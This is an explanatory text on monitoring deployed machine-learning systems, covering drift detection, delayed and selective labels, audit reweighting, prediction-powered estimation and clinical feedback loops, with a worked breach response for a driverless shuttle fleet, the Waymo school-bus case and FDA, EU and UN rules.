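Checking images in groups is more reliable than checking them one at a time, but the monitor has to wait for a group to accumulate. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, examined this trade-off for drones that classify scenes from the air. They trained three networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. On the collection that caused the larger losses, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the smallest network and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the best one. Unlike at the fifth hospital, the shift harmed every model they tried.

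They then tested whether ready-made software would detect the shift. Methods that judge each image separately were fast, taking 0.1 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, but inaccurate. Their AUC for distinguishing shifted images from ordinary ones was 0.71 to 0.77 with the smallest network. When set to catch 95% of the shifted images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones.

Methods that compare a window of 16, 32 or 64 images with reference data generally did better, and improved as the window grew. One test was reliable with only 16 images, while another rarely detected the shift until it had more. The ranking changed with the network and the photographs, so an operator can't simply adopt the method that did best here. Almansour and Tonguz measured how often each method detected a shift in windows that had shifted. An operator would also need to know the false-alarm rate on unchanged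 images and allow for repeated checks, as with any other indicator.

Their timings leave out the wait for the window to fill. A drone that takes a picture every two seconds needs just over two minutes to fill a 64-picture window. That is too slow to prevent a collision, but it would be fast enough for the shuttle depot, which can't clean a lens until the vehicle comes in.

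## Estimating performance when correct answers are late or missing

To measure performance after an alarm about changed inputs, an operator needs correct answers, which often don't exist yet. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave and receives the correct answers 37 days late.

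Correct answers can also take a lot of work to obtain, as when a clinician has to read a patient's whole record. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Most health organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, according to *AI Monitoring*, by the American non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement.

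### Why the checked cases are not typical

Some correct answers are never available because an earlier decision determines whose outcome is seen. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes this as the problem of selective labels. For example, a lender sees repayments only from the applicants it approved, and a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in patients a doctor sends for testing.

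For example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a disease. Doctors test all 100 and find the disease in 30. They also test 90 of the other 900 because of their symptoms, and find it in 9. Among the tested patients, the model flagged 30 of 39 cases, or 77%. But if another 16 of the 810 untested patients have the disease, which the hospital's records would not show, the model flagged only 30 of 55 cases, or 55%.

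The shuttle operator has the same problem if staff review footage only after a hard stop or a complaint. They will not find cases where both sensors missed a person who waited for the shuttle to pass, because those cases cause neither.

### Random audits, targeted audits and confidence

Suppose a roadside camera records 10,000 crossings in a month. The operator doesn't know that hazy lenses on the shuttles' cameras have raised their overall miss rate to 1.9%, which means they missed 190 people.

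The simplest approach is for staff to review 500 crossings chosen at random. If they find 10 misses, the estimated miss rate is 2.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. This method assumes only that every crossing had the same chance of selection and that the reviewers judge correctly. It works under any kind of drift, but it is inefficient because the detector was correct on 490 of the 500 crossings reviewed.

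Staff can find more misses by concentrating their reviews on risky cases. Suppose the camera and the laser scanner disagree on 600 of the 10,000 crossings. If the scanner misses one in twenty of the people the camera misses, as it did in testing, about 180 of the 190 camera misses are among those 600. The other 10 are among the remaining 9,400 crossings, because neither sensor detected the person. If staff review 300 of the disagreements and 200 of the remaining crossings, they will typically find 90 misses in the first group and none in the second.

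The reviews found 90 misses in 500 crossings, or 18%, but the operator has to reweight this figure because staff reviewed a larger share of the disagreements than of the other crossings. They reviewed half of the disagreements, so each of those counts twice, and each of the other reviewed crossings counts 47 times. All 90 misses were disagreements, so they represent 180 misses, and the estimate is 1.8%. It will usually be within half a percentage point of the truth, compared with 1.2 points for the random audit.

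However, this audit reveals little about the people whom both sensors missed. About one audit in five would find such a person among the 200 ordinary crossings, and finding one would raise the estimate from 1.8% to about 2.3%. If staff reviewed only disagreements, they would never find these people, and no weighting could correct for their absence. Reweighting therefore requires that every kind of case has some chance of selection and that the operator knows this chance.

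When doctors or loan officers choose which cases to check, the operator has to use records to estimate each case's chance of being checked. Ulichney and Coston combine a correction for this selection with a correction for a new population. If a certain kind of patient has a one-in-five chance of getting a test and is twice as common at the new hospital, each tested patient of that kind counts 5 × 2 = 10 times. In experiments with intensive-care records, their method tracked the true error better than methods that corrected for only the selection or only the change in population.

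Weighting needs two further assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data. The recorded facts must explain who got tested, and the relation between those facts and the outcome must be the same in both places. If a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell in a way nobody writes down, the weights will be wrong.

Another approach avoids human review by using the model's own confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that an answer is right. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 1,000 with 70%, and those figures are accurate, 1,600 of its 2,000 answers should be right. Guan and Zhou found that average confidence moved in the same direction as performance at both hospitals in their study. But the method doesn't suit estimating how many pedestrians a detector misses, because the detector usually gives no confidence for a person it missed.

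Estimating the error rate from confidence also fails under concept drift. Suppose another part of the shuttle's software predicts whether a person at the kerb will wait. At release, it predicts "will wait" with an average confidence of 97%, and 3% of those people step out. Over the following months, pedestrians learn that the shuttles always brake, and 10% now step out. The images look the same, so the confidence stays at 97% and the estimated error rate at 3%. In a random audit of 500 such predictions, reviewers would find about 50 people stepping out instead of the estimated 15.

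### Correcting many automatic labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimation combines a small random audit with automatic labels. For the shuttles, the automatic labeller might be a large model that is too slow to drive a vehicle but can process the recorded video overnight. It labels all 10,000 crossings and reports misses in 1.5%. Staff then review 500 further crossings, chosen at random from the same month, which the labeller has also processed. The labeller reports 8 misses among them (1.6%) and the staff find 10 (2.0%), so it understates the miss rate by 0.4 points. The corrected estimate is

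1.5% + (2.0% − 1.6%) = 1.9%

The uncertainty has two parts, one from the 10,000 automatic labels and one from the correction. If the labeller's only errors in the audit were the two misses it overlooked, the variance is

0.015 × 0.985 / 10,000 + 0.004 × 0.996 / 500 ≈ 0.0000095

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.31 points, so the 95% interval is 1.9% plus or minus 0.6 points.

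| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human reviews alone | 2.0% | 0.8% to 3.2% |
| 10,000 automatic labels alone | 1.5% | 1.3% to 1.7% |
| Both combined | 1.9% | 1.3% to 2.5% |
| Both combined, with 1,000 human reviews and the same error rates | 1.9% | 1.4% to 2.4% |

The narrowest interval is wrong because it ignores the labeller's errors. The combined interval is half as wide as the one from human reviews alone, and staff would have to review about 2,000 crossings to match it without the labeller. But it still extends down to the approved 1.3%, so the operator can't yet claim that the miss rate has risen. The interval is also only a rough guide, because the correction is based on just two crossings, and one more would have moved the estimate by 0.2 percentage points.

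More automatic labels would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave an error of 0.55 points. More human reviews or a better labeller would help more. If the labeller had overlooked four misses and flagged two that didn't happen, the correction would still be 0.4 points, but the interval would widen to about 0.9% to 2.9%.

The method makes no assumption about how good the labeller is, but the human reviews must come from the same period and conditions as the automatic labels. An operator who measured the correction in June can't reuse it in December, because haze may hide people from the labeller too. If the labeller understated misses by one point in December, the June correction would leave the estimate 0.6 points too low.

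The labeller can also change when its developer updates it. For automatic judges of medical systems, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends rerunning the judge on a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to see whether it has changed, and having clinicians review fresh cases to see whether it is still reliable on current patients. The fresh sample should include outputs that the judge rejected as well as those it accepted.

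Hospitals can get labels automatically from their written reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the imaging model's predictions. Administrators inspect the cases that don't match. According to the review, these substitute labels introduce their own errors. Inspecting only the mismatches would miss cases where the report and the imaging model are wrong in the same way, so a hospital would also need to check some of the matches.

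Targeted audits and automatic labels can be combined. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that earlier prediction-powered methods choose cases for human review uniformly. Clinicians could instead review more of the cases where the automatic labels are least reliable, with the same reweighting as before.

### How much sooner the alarm comes

The interval for one month of crossings is valid if the operator calculates it once. Zhang and colleagues built their prediction-powered risk monitor for repeated checks. It feeds corrected estimates into the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 with automatic labels.

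In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to small photographs that a network was classifying, while a larger network supplied automatic labels. The average error since the start of monitoring passed the permitted limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm about 160 steps later, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one about 200 steps later. A third monitor, which used no true labels after release, never raised an alarm.

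In another experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with automatic labels and step 530 without. When the weakest of five models supplied the labels, the alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with no labeller. With the strongest, it came at step 461. Zhang and colleagues also had the monitor adjust how much it relied on the automatic labels, based on how closely they had tracked the true labels in earlier steps. This brought the alarm forward to step 509 with the weakest labeller and step 450 with the strongest.

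Unless they stated otherwise, the researchers allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%. An operator who wanted 5% would have to wait longer. The guarantee also requires that cases be independent and that true labels come from a random sample of current cases. When labels arrive only at intervals, as with a weekly audit, one version of the monitor estimates performance without labels in between. That estimate relies on an assumption about the model's errors that is hard to check.

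The gains are smaller than the shuttle's interval might suggest, partly because a corrected estimate can fall below zero or rise above 100%, and the test has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay. For a shuttle fleet whose miss rate is 1.9% from the start, against a limit of 1.3%, the formula gives a delay of about 3,800 human reviews without the labeller and 2,500 with it. This assumes a 5% false-alarm limit, 20 automatic labels per review and a test tuned to a rise of this size. At 50 reviews a week, the operator would wait about a year with the labeller instead of a year and a half.

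### Rerunning old cases under new conditions

Leest and colleagues estimate performance without correct answers for current cases. They take old cases with known outcomes, alter them to resemble current conditions, and run the model on them again.

To do this, they have to know why the data changed. In the streaming example, recorded listening time might fall because subscribers have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. It might also fall because the software failed to match some listening records to accounts and filled in zeros, while subscribers are as loyal as before. The recorded data can look the same in both cases.

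The usual estimates each assume a single cause for a shift in the data, either a change in behaviour or a recording fault. Leest and colleagues measured the model by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of departures it predicted. Reweighting old cases to match the new data estimated this score with an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed. When the records were faulty, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. A method that treats every shift as a recording fault had errors of 0.41 for the change in behaviour and 0.05 for the fault.

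The researchers therefore reproduce both changes:

1. Find out from the system's logs which recording steps have changed, such as 60% of ages now missing.
2. Introduce the same fault into the old cases, and fill the gaps the way the live system does.
3. Reweight the old cases to match today's population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against the known outcomes.

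They tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, after adding faults to the data. The table shows the average error of the estimated F1 score, in hundredths, when values were missing.

| Data | Assume the old score still holds | Reweight only | Reproduce both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 4.81 | 3.99 | 2.63 |
| Subscriptions | 11.21 | 9.87 | 6.84 |
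| Loans | 2.90 | 3.45 | 3.39 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate, but for loans, assuming that nothing had changed worked slightly better. For subscriptions, the remaining error averaged nearly seven points, so an operator can't rely on the estimate to detect a five-point drop.

The method can also estimate how much a repair would help by running the old cases with and without one fault. In a twelve-week example with five faults, the most conspicuous fault in week 6 was a failure to match many people's records to their subscriber profiles. Fixing it would have helped little, while correcting the payment categories would have helped the most. By week 12, updating some badly outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

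In week 8 of the same example, the estimate failed seriously by missing a sharp fall in the model's performance. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and performance fell even without the introduced faults. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. Their method assumes that people with the same unaffected characteristics behave as they did before, so it can't reproduce a change in that behaviour. With answers arriving 37 days late, the operator would have learned of the drop around week 13.

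The main experiments also assumed that the operator had correctly identified every fault. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as the operator knew about fewer of the faults. All the faults were simulated in tables of data, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a live system or on images.

The shuttle operator could still try the idea by adding haze to the acceptance-test recordings, weighting them to match the current share of night crossings, and running the detector again. This would estimate today's miss rate and the benefit of cleaning the lenses. It would not detect changes in pedestrian behavior.

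### When the system changes the outcome it predicts

Some correct answers never appear because somebody acted on the prediction. For example, hospitals use software to warn early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the event that would have confirmed the warning doesn't happen, and a simple count records the warning as a false alarm.

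Suppose such a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. Of the 900 patients it does not flag, 18 deteriorate. The table shows how the system appears to perform as treatment improves, although its predictions are the same in every row.

| Deteriorations prevented among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Share of deteriorating patients who were flagged |
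|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 69% |
| Half | 20% | 53% |
| Nine-tenths | 4% | 18% |

If a hospital set an alarm for when either figure fell below a limit, better treatment could set it off. If nurses began to ignore the warnings, both figures would rise, and the system would appear to improve while more patients deteriorated.

Some published results are hard to interpret because staff may have acted on the model's predictions. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. It ranked patients well overall, but most of those it flagged did not return. IHI concludes that the ranking score hid a problem, since staff who get mostly wrong alerts soon ignore them. That concern is fair, but if staff were already acting on the alerts, some of the flagged patients may have stayed out of hospital because of the care they received.

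Measuring patient outcomes avoids part of this problem. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the system's alert within three hours. However, the study did not assign quick responses at random, so patients who received one may still have differed in other ways.

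Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of a lender that charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

They propose testing whether a prediction affects the outcome by assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. Their simplest model assumes the effect is the same for everyone. If 20% of people have the outcome after one prediction and 15% after the other, their formula gives about 440 people per group. If the rates are 20% and 19%, it gives about 12,000. At those sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, so an operator would want roughly twice as many people. Few hospitals could justify giving thousands of patients random predictions, and the researchers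 acknowledge that such a test may be unethical or too expensive.

### What the remedies cost

A hospital can recover the missing answers by holding some patients out of the system, so that doctors treat them without seeing its predictions. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on care without it. However, holding patients out can harm them. In the sepsis example, suppose that early treatment prevents half of the deteriorations and that held-out patients don't get it. If the hospital held out 100 patients whom the system would have flagged, about 40 would deteriorate instead of 20. The hospital would learn the share of flagged patients who deteriorate without early treatment to within about 10 percentage points.

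A hospital could instead stop the treatment for everyone for a while. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that this leaves the treatment team without work. They prefer a randomised trial where possible, because the hospital can keep treating the same number of people. The hospital can then use the untreated group to measure how well the model predicts outcomes without treatment, but the usual analysis discards the data from everyone who was treated.

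Chen and colleagues use the treated patients too. They estimate each patient's risk without treatment and use it to reweight the treated group. If 15% of patients would return to hospital without a follow-up call, a treated patient with a 30% risk counts twice in the group of people who would have returned. A second set of weights uses the treated patients' actual outcomes and an estimate of how much the call helped each of them. Chen and colleagues average the two results to get the final figure for the treated group.

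The method was tested on data from a trial at the University of Michigan's hospital, in which 1,518 discharged patients were randomly assigned to get a follow-up call or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model predicted readmission better than its existing score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the usual analysis needed more than 1,000 patients, while the new analysis needed about 200. Including the treated patients without reweighting required nearly 500, but it can favour the wrong model. A model that gives high scores to the patients whom the calls help most will look worse, because the calls prevent many of them from being readmitted.

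The method depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and treatment effect, and on random assignment. Many hospitals instead treat everyone above a fixed risk score, so reweighting ordinary records can't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) add in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that this problem becomes more likely as a model gets more accurate.

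They looked for an indicator that would work without a trial. Their model predicts each patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment. After the doctor decides, the hospital compares the outcome with the risk predicted for the option the patient received. The indicator goes up when predictions are more extreme than the outcomes justify. A patient who had an appointment and stayed well no longer counts as a false alarm, because the prediction already accounted for the appointment.

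In simulations, the researchers made the model worse after 500 patients and compared several monitors, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the model got worse for everybody, partly because treatment had already lowered its score before the model got worse. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that took treatment into account, the one based on overconfident predictions was consistently the best at detecting the change. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data.

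This indicator is harder to explain than the share of alerts that were right, and a small group of patients with inaccurate predictions can trigger it. When calculated from ordinary records, it also assumes that the recorded facts account for the doctors' choices. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another option, CheckerBoard, which tries to determine whether drift comes from the model's own influence or from outside causes. A hospital needs to know which before it retrains a model, because a new model trained on records shaped by successful treatment could classify high-risk patients as safe.

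## Responding to a breach and reporting it

In week 9 of the CUSUM example, the shuttle operator's running score of missed pedestrians reaches its limit and sets off the alarm. The depot has let the camera lenses become hazy, but nobody in the control room knows that yet. They know only that staff found 17 misses in the 200 night crossings they reviewed over the last four weeks, a rate of 8.5% against a ceiling of 6%. Suppose the fleet has ten shuttles and about 1,000 people a month cross in front of them at night. All figures for the fleet are illustrative.

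### Confirming the breach

The operator first checks whether the way events are counted has changed. A new reviewer may record a late detection as a miss where the previous one did not, or a software update may cause dusk to be logged as night. A second reviewer can judge the same clips without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts, and an engineer can check the clocks and software versions in an hour or two.

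Staff next review another 300 night crossings from the same month, because the 8.5% is a poor estimate. It comes from the weeks that set off the alarm, and weeks picked out for being bad tend to overstate the true rate. The staff find 30 misses, or 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. Even the lower end is above the ceiling, so the operator declares a breach.

### Finding the cause

The operator sorts the 300 crossings by shuttle, software version, weather and maintenance record. Most of these comparisons reveal nothing, but one does:

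| Night since the last lens cleaning | Crossings reviewed | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Second | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 100 | 16 | 16% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the first and third nights, but something other than the haze could have caused it, such as rain on most of the third nights. To test this safely, depot staff can park a shuttle in the dark facing a dummy, record it, wipe the lens and record it again. If the detector finds the dummy from much further away after the wipe, the haze is at least part of the problem.

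The operator also has to find out why the lenses were dirty. If the depot continues to clean only every third night, the haze will return.

Ratiu and colleagues call for a root-cause analysis of every SPI violation, but warn that engineers may not find the cause quickly or precisely enough to respond well. Causes are harder to trace in end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan raised this difficulty at a UN working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. An operator therefore can't always wait for a diagnosis before making the fleet safer.

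### Estimating the present risk

A camera miss is dangerous mainly when the laser scanner misses the same person. If the scanner still works as well as it did in testing, hazy lenses will result in both sensors missing the same person about 5 times a month across this fleet, above the limit of 3 in the safety case.

Whatever dirtied the camera lenses may also have dirtied the scanners and made them less reliable. If the scanners now miss 10% of the people the cameras miss, instead of 5%, 10 people a month would go undetected by both. The 300 reviewed crossings are too few to show which rate is right, because they would contain only one or two such misses at 5% and three at 10%. The operator should choose a restriction that would be acceptable at either rate.

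### Lower speed, a smaller ODD or a grounded fleet

Ratiu and colleagues list restrictions that range from driving more slowly to grounding the fleet in an extreme case. An intermediate restriction is to exclude some areas with a geofence (a virtual boundary on the map).

Lower speed helps because the operator counts a miss only if the camera hasn't found the person by the point when ordinary braking must begin. With a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, a shuttle needs 15.5 metres to stop from 25 km/h but only 6.4 metres from 15 km/h. At the lower speed, the camera therefore has another nine metres in which to find the person. Staff can check the effect by replaying the 30 missed crossings. Suppose the camera found 21 of the people before the shuttle was within 6.4 metres of them. At 15 km/h, only the other 9 would count as misses, a rate of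 3%. Both sensors would then miss 1.5 people in 1,000 if the scanner performs as well as in testing, and 3 in 1,000 if it misses people twice as often. The second figure meets the limit with no margin.

A lower speed would do little about a fault that doesn't depend on speed. If the shuttles failed to recognise a temporary red light, for example, slowing them from 25 km/h to 15 would not stop them from driving through it. The operator could instead shrink the ODD by removing the street with the roadworks from the route. This works when the operator knows where or when the danger occurs and the vehicles can reliably recognise the new boundary. Suspending the night service would remove all the night-time misses, but some passengers would walk home along unlit roads or drive after drinking, and the operator should count those risks too.

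Grounding the fleet makes sense when the possible harm is severe and the operator can't identify conditions in which the shuttles are still safe. It also makes sense when the vehicles can no longer detect whether they are inside the ODD, because narrowing the ODD would not help. Even then, the shuttles should normally finish their trips or return to the depot, since stopping ten vehicles wherever they are would create a new hazard. In a British paper for the UN working group, "remote termination" means disabling a vehicle's automated driving from a distance until somebody lifts the order (GlobalAutoRegs).

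Ratiu and colleagues make the time allowed for a response depend on the added risk and the size of the fleet. A simple estimate of the harm from waiting combines the two:

extra events = (present rate − permitted rate) × exposure per night × nights of delay

If ten shuttles make a total of 1,000 night crossings a month, an excess of 2 joint misses per 1,000 crossings means one extra joint miss about every 15 nights. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles with the same fault would have six or seven extra joint misses every night. The small operator can reasonably take two days to confirm the breach, but the large one should slow its vehicles within hours and investigate afterwards.

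The urgency of a breach depends on what safeguards remain as well as on its size. A 10% miss rate for a camera backed up by a good scanner is less urgent than a slightly high rate of misses by both, because no other sensor backs up the scanner. Ratiu and colleagues make a similar distinction between claims near the bottom of a safety case, which can fail fairly often without much harm, and claims near the top, whose failure means people are being hurt.

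### Why the fleet may have to act when no single shuttle should stop

Throughout the nine weeks, none of the shuttles had an obvious reason to stop. Each met about 100 people a month at night. With hazy lenses, a shuttle's two sensors would both miss the same person about once every two months, compared with once every five months with clean lenses. Passengers wouldn't notice the difference, and the onboard monitor can't react to a person neither sensor has detected.

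Staff can't learn much about a single vehicle from the reviewed sample either. They review 50 night crossings a week, or five per shuttle. On average, a shuttle with clean lenses would have one camera miss every five weeks and a shuttle with hazy lenses would have one every two weeks, so staff who stopped a shuttle after a miss would mostly be reacting to chance. Combined across ten shuttles, the same counts trigger an alarm within a month.

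An operator can withdraw a single shuttle with a cracked lens, but a problem with the cleaning schedule or software version affects the whole fleet, so the correction has to cover every shuttle, including those that haven't missed anybody yet. The operator also shouldn't close a breach by withdrawing the shuttle with the most misses, because one shuttle will have the most even if all ten are equally bad.

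### Repairing, verifying and closing

The depot cleans every lens that evening and goes back to nightly cleaning. The operator keeps the 15 km/h limit at night until it has evidence that the repair worked.

An improvement over the next few weeks is weak evidence that the depot's fix worked. If the alarm was false, results would probably have improved whatever the depot did, because a run of bad luck usually ends. The depot test with the dummy is more convincing because only the lens changes between the two recordings.

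The operator also needs new counts from the street. If the miss rate is back at 4%, staff have to review about 800 night crossings to have roughly an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is below 6%. This would take 16 weeks at 50 crossings a week, but less than a month if they review nearly every night crossing. After a breach, the operator therefore needs extra reviewers both before and after the repair.

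While the shuttles are limited to 15 km/h, the reviewers must still record whether the camera detected each person at 15.5 metres. If they use the later braking point for the lower speed, the miss rate will look good even if the lenses are still hazy, and will rise again when the limit ends. The operator can then restore normal speed on two shuttles first and on the rest a week or two later.

Before closing the breach, the operator revises the safety case. Its claim about clean lenses relied on nightly cleaning, and nothing in the operator's system prevented the depot from changing the schedule. In the revised case, the operator might require the safety manager's approval for any schedule change and add an automatic haze check when each shuttle leaves the depot. Ratiu and colleagues also list changes to maintenance intervals, training data and the indicators themselves as possible responses.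 The operator can add an indicator to test whether the response worked.

The shuttles ran at 10% for weeks without hitting anyone, but collisions are so rare that this is almost no evidence that raising the ceiling from 6% to 10% would be safe. A better scanner would be a good reason to raise it, because the operator could show by calculation that fewer joint misses would result.

### How an update changes the baseline

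The developer might also retrain the detector on hazy images so that dirty lenses matter less. The new version needs its own baseline. Suppose the new version misses fewer people at night but more by day:

| Version | Day miss rate | Night miss rate | Overall, 10% of crossings at night | Overall, 30% at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.30% | 1.90% |
| Retrained | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.56% | 1.88% |

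The update makes the overall rate worse with the original timetable. It leaves the rate unchanged when about 29% of crossings take place at night, so it makes the rate very slightly better with the longer evening service. A developer who tested only on night images would have reported a clear improvement.

Comparing two versions of a detector on the same recordings takes less data than comparing them on separate samples. In 1,000 recorded night crossings, the retrained detector might find 25 people whom the old one missed and miss 15 whom the old one found. That net gain of 10 people lowers the miss rate from 4% to 3%, but a 25-to-15 split could easily be chance. Engineers should also look at each of the 15 new misses. If most of them are children, the operator should probably reject the update even though the average improved.

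After the release, alarms tuned to the old version may miss deterioration in the new one. If the operator keeps the 4% baseline, the retrained detector can deteriorate from 3% back to 4% without an alarm. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, small losses can accumulate. A rule that lets each update be up to half a percentage point worse than its predecessor would allow a rise from 4% to 6.5% in five updates, which is past the ceiling. The operator should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the originally approved version.

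### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A medical device manufacturer in the United States normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change to its product. If it had to apply again every time it retrained a model, it might leave an outdated model in use for months. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

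The FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria that each new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

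For example, the plan for a program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might allow retraining with images from new scanner models, provided that on a fixed, untouched test set the retrained program still finds at least 95% of cases and performs no worse for any listed patient group. If a retrained version finds only 94%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Extending the program to detect a second disease would fall outside the plan and need its own submission.

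The manufacturer proposes the criteria and the FDA reviews them, so the protection depends on how well they match real use. A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time. If the hospital's patients change, each new version may pass a test that no longer represents them. Developers who test repeatedly on the same images will also tend to keep the versions that happen to do well on those images.

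Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" that would require a new assessment if the provider defines it in advance and the initial conformity assessment covers it. For vehicles, the Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers run an audited AI management system covering data, model development and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, model updates would then not need to be approved again.

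### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Based on how far Waymo's cars drive, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

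School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing vehicles. By late November, the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August. Outsiders supplied both this count and the first public warning.

The district reported that five of the 19 violations came in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to fix the problem. Fourteen violations in about two and a half months, followed by five in less than one, don't show improvement. But these counts can't give a failure rate because they don't include how many times Waymo cars encountered a stopped bus. Nineteen violations would be a failure rate of about 1% in 2,000 encounters, but nearly 10% in 200. More cars on the road could also have raised the November count without any change in how they drove.

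The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when buses pick up and drop off children. This would have temporarily reduced the ODD, but Waymo declined. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a software update that Waymo had already installed in November.

After that, the district recorded more violations in December and January, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. A recall is complete once every car has the update, but only counts of violations on the street can show whether the update worked. The buses' cameras supplied those counts, which gave Waymo a good reason to restrict its service while it worked on a better repair.

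### What the new UN rules require

The UN forum adopted its rules for automated driving in two forms on 24 June 2026, because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. One is a global technical regulation. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so it could apply to the shuttles.

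Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the United Nations (2026) treaty notification, dated 30 July 2026. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, but can give written notice that it will not.

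Under the January draft, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Each vehicle must also store safety-related data that investigators can retrieve in a standard format, which should help them find causes.

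The draft had three levels of reporting, which Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, lists in its comments to NHTSA: timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. A slow rise in the shuttles' miss rate without a collision would fit best in the periodic reports, so the authority might learn of it long after the operator's alarm.

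The rules set no common numerical limit, so each manufacturer has to justify its own, as under UL 4600. For example, the rules require driving that does not cause a collision, but Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The accompanying guidance creates no new obligations, but a May 2026 draft includes reporting templates that define when an occurrence counts as critical, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

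The European Commission proposed amendments on in-service monitoring and reporting in October 2026. It also presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. For telling crashes from normal driving, GlobalAutoRegs gives an AUC of 0.88 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.83 for the time to collision. This makes distance a candidate indicator, but crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most alarms from a distance threshold could still be false. Driverless vehicles may also follow at different distances than human drivers do, and so need different thresholds.

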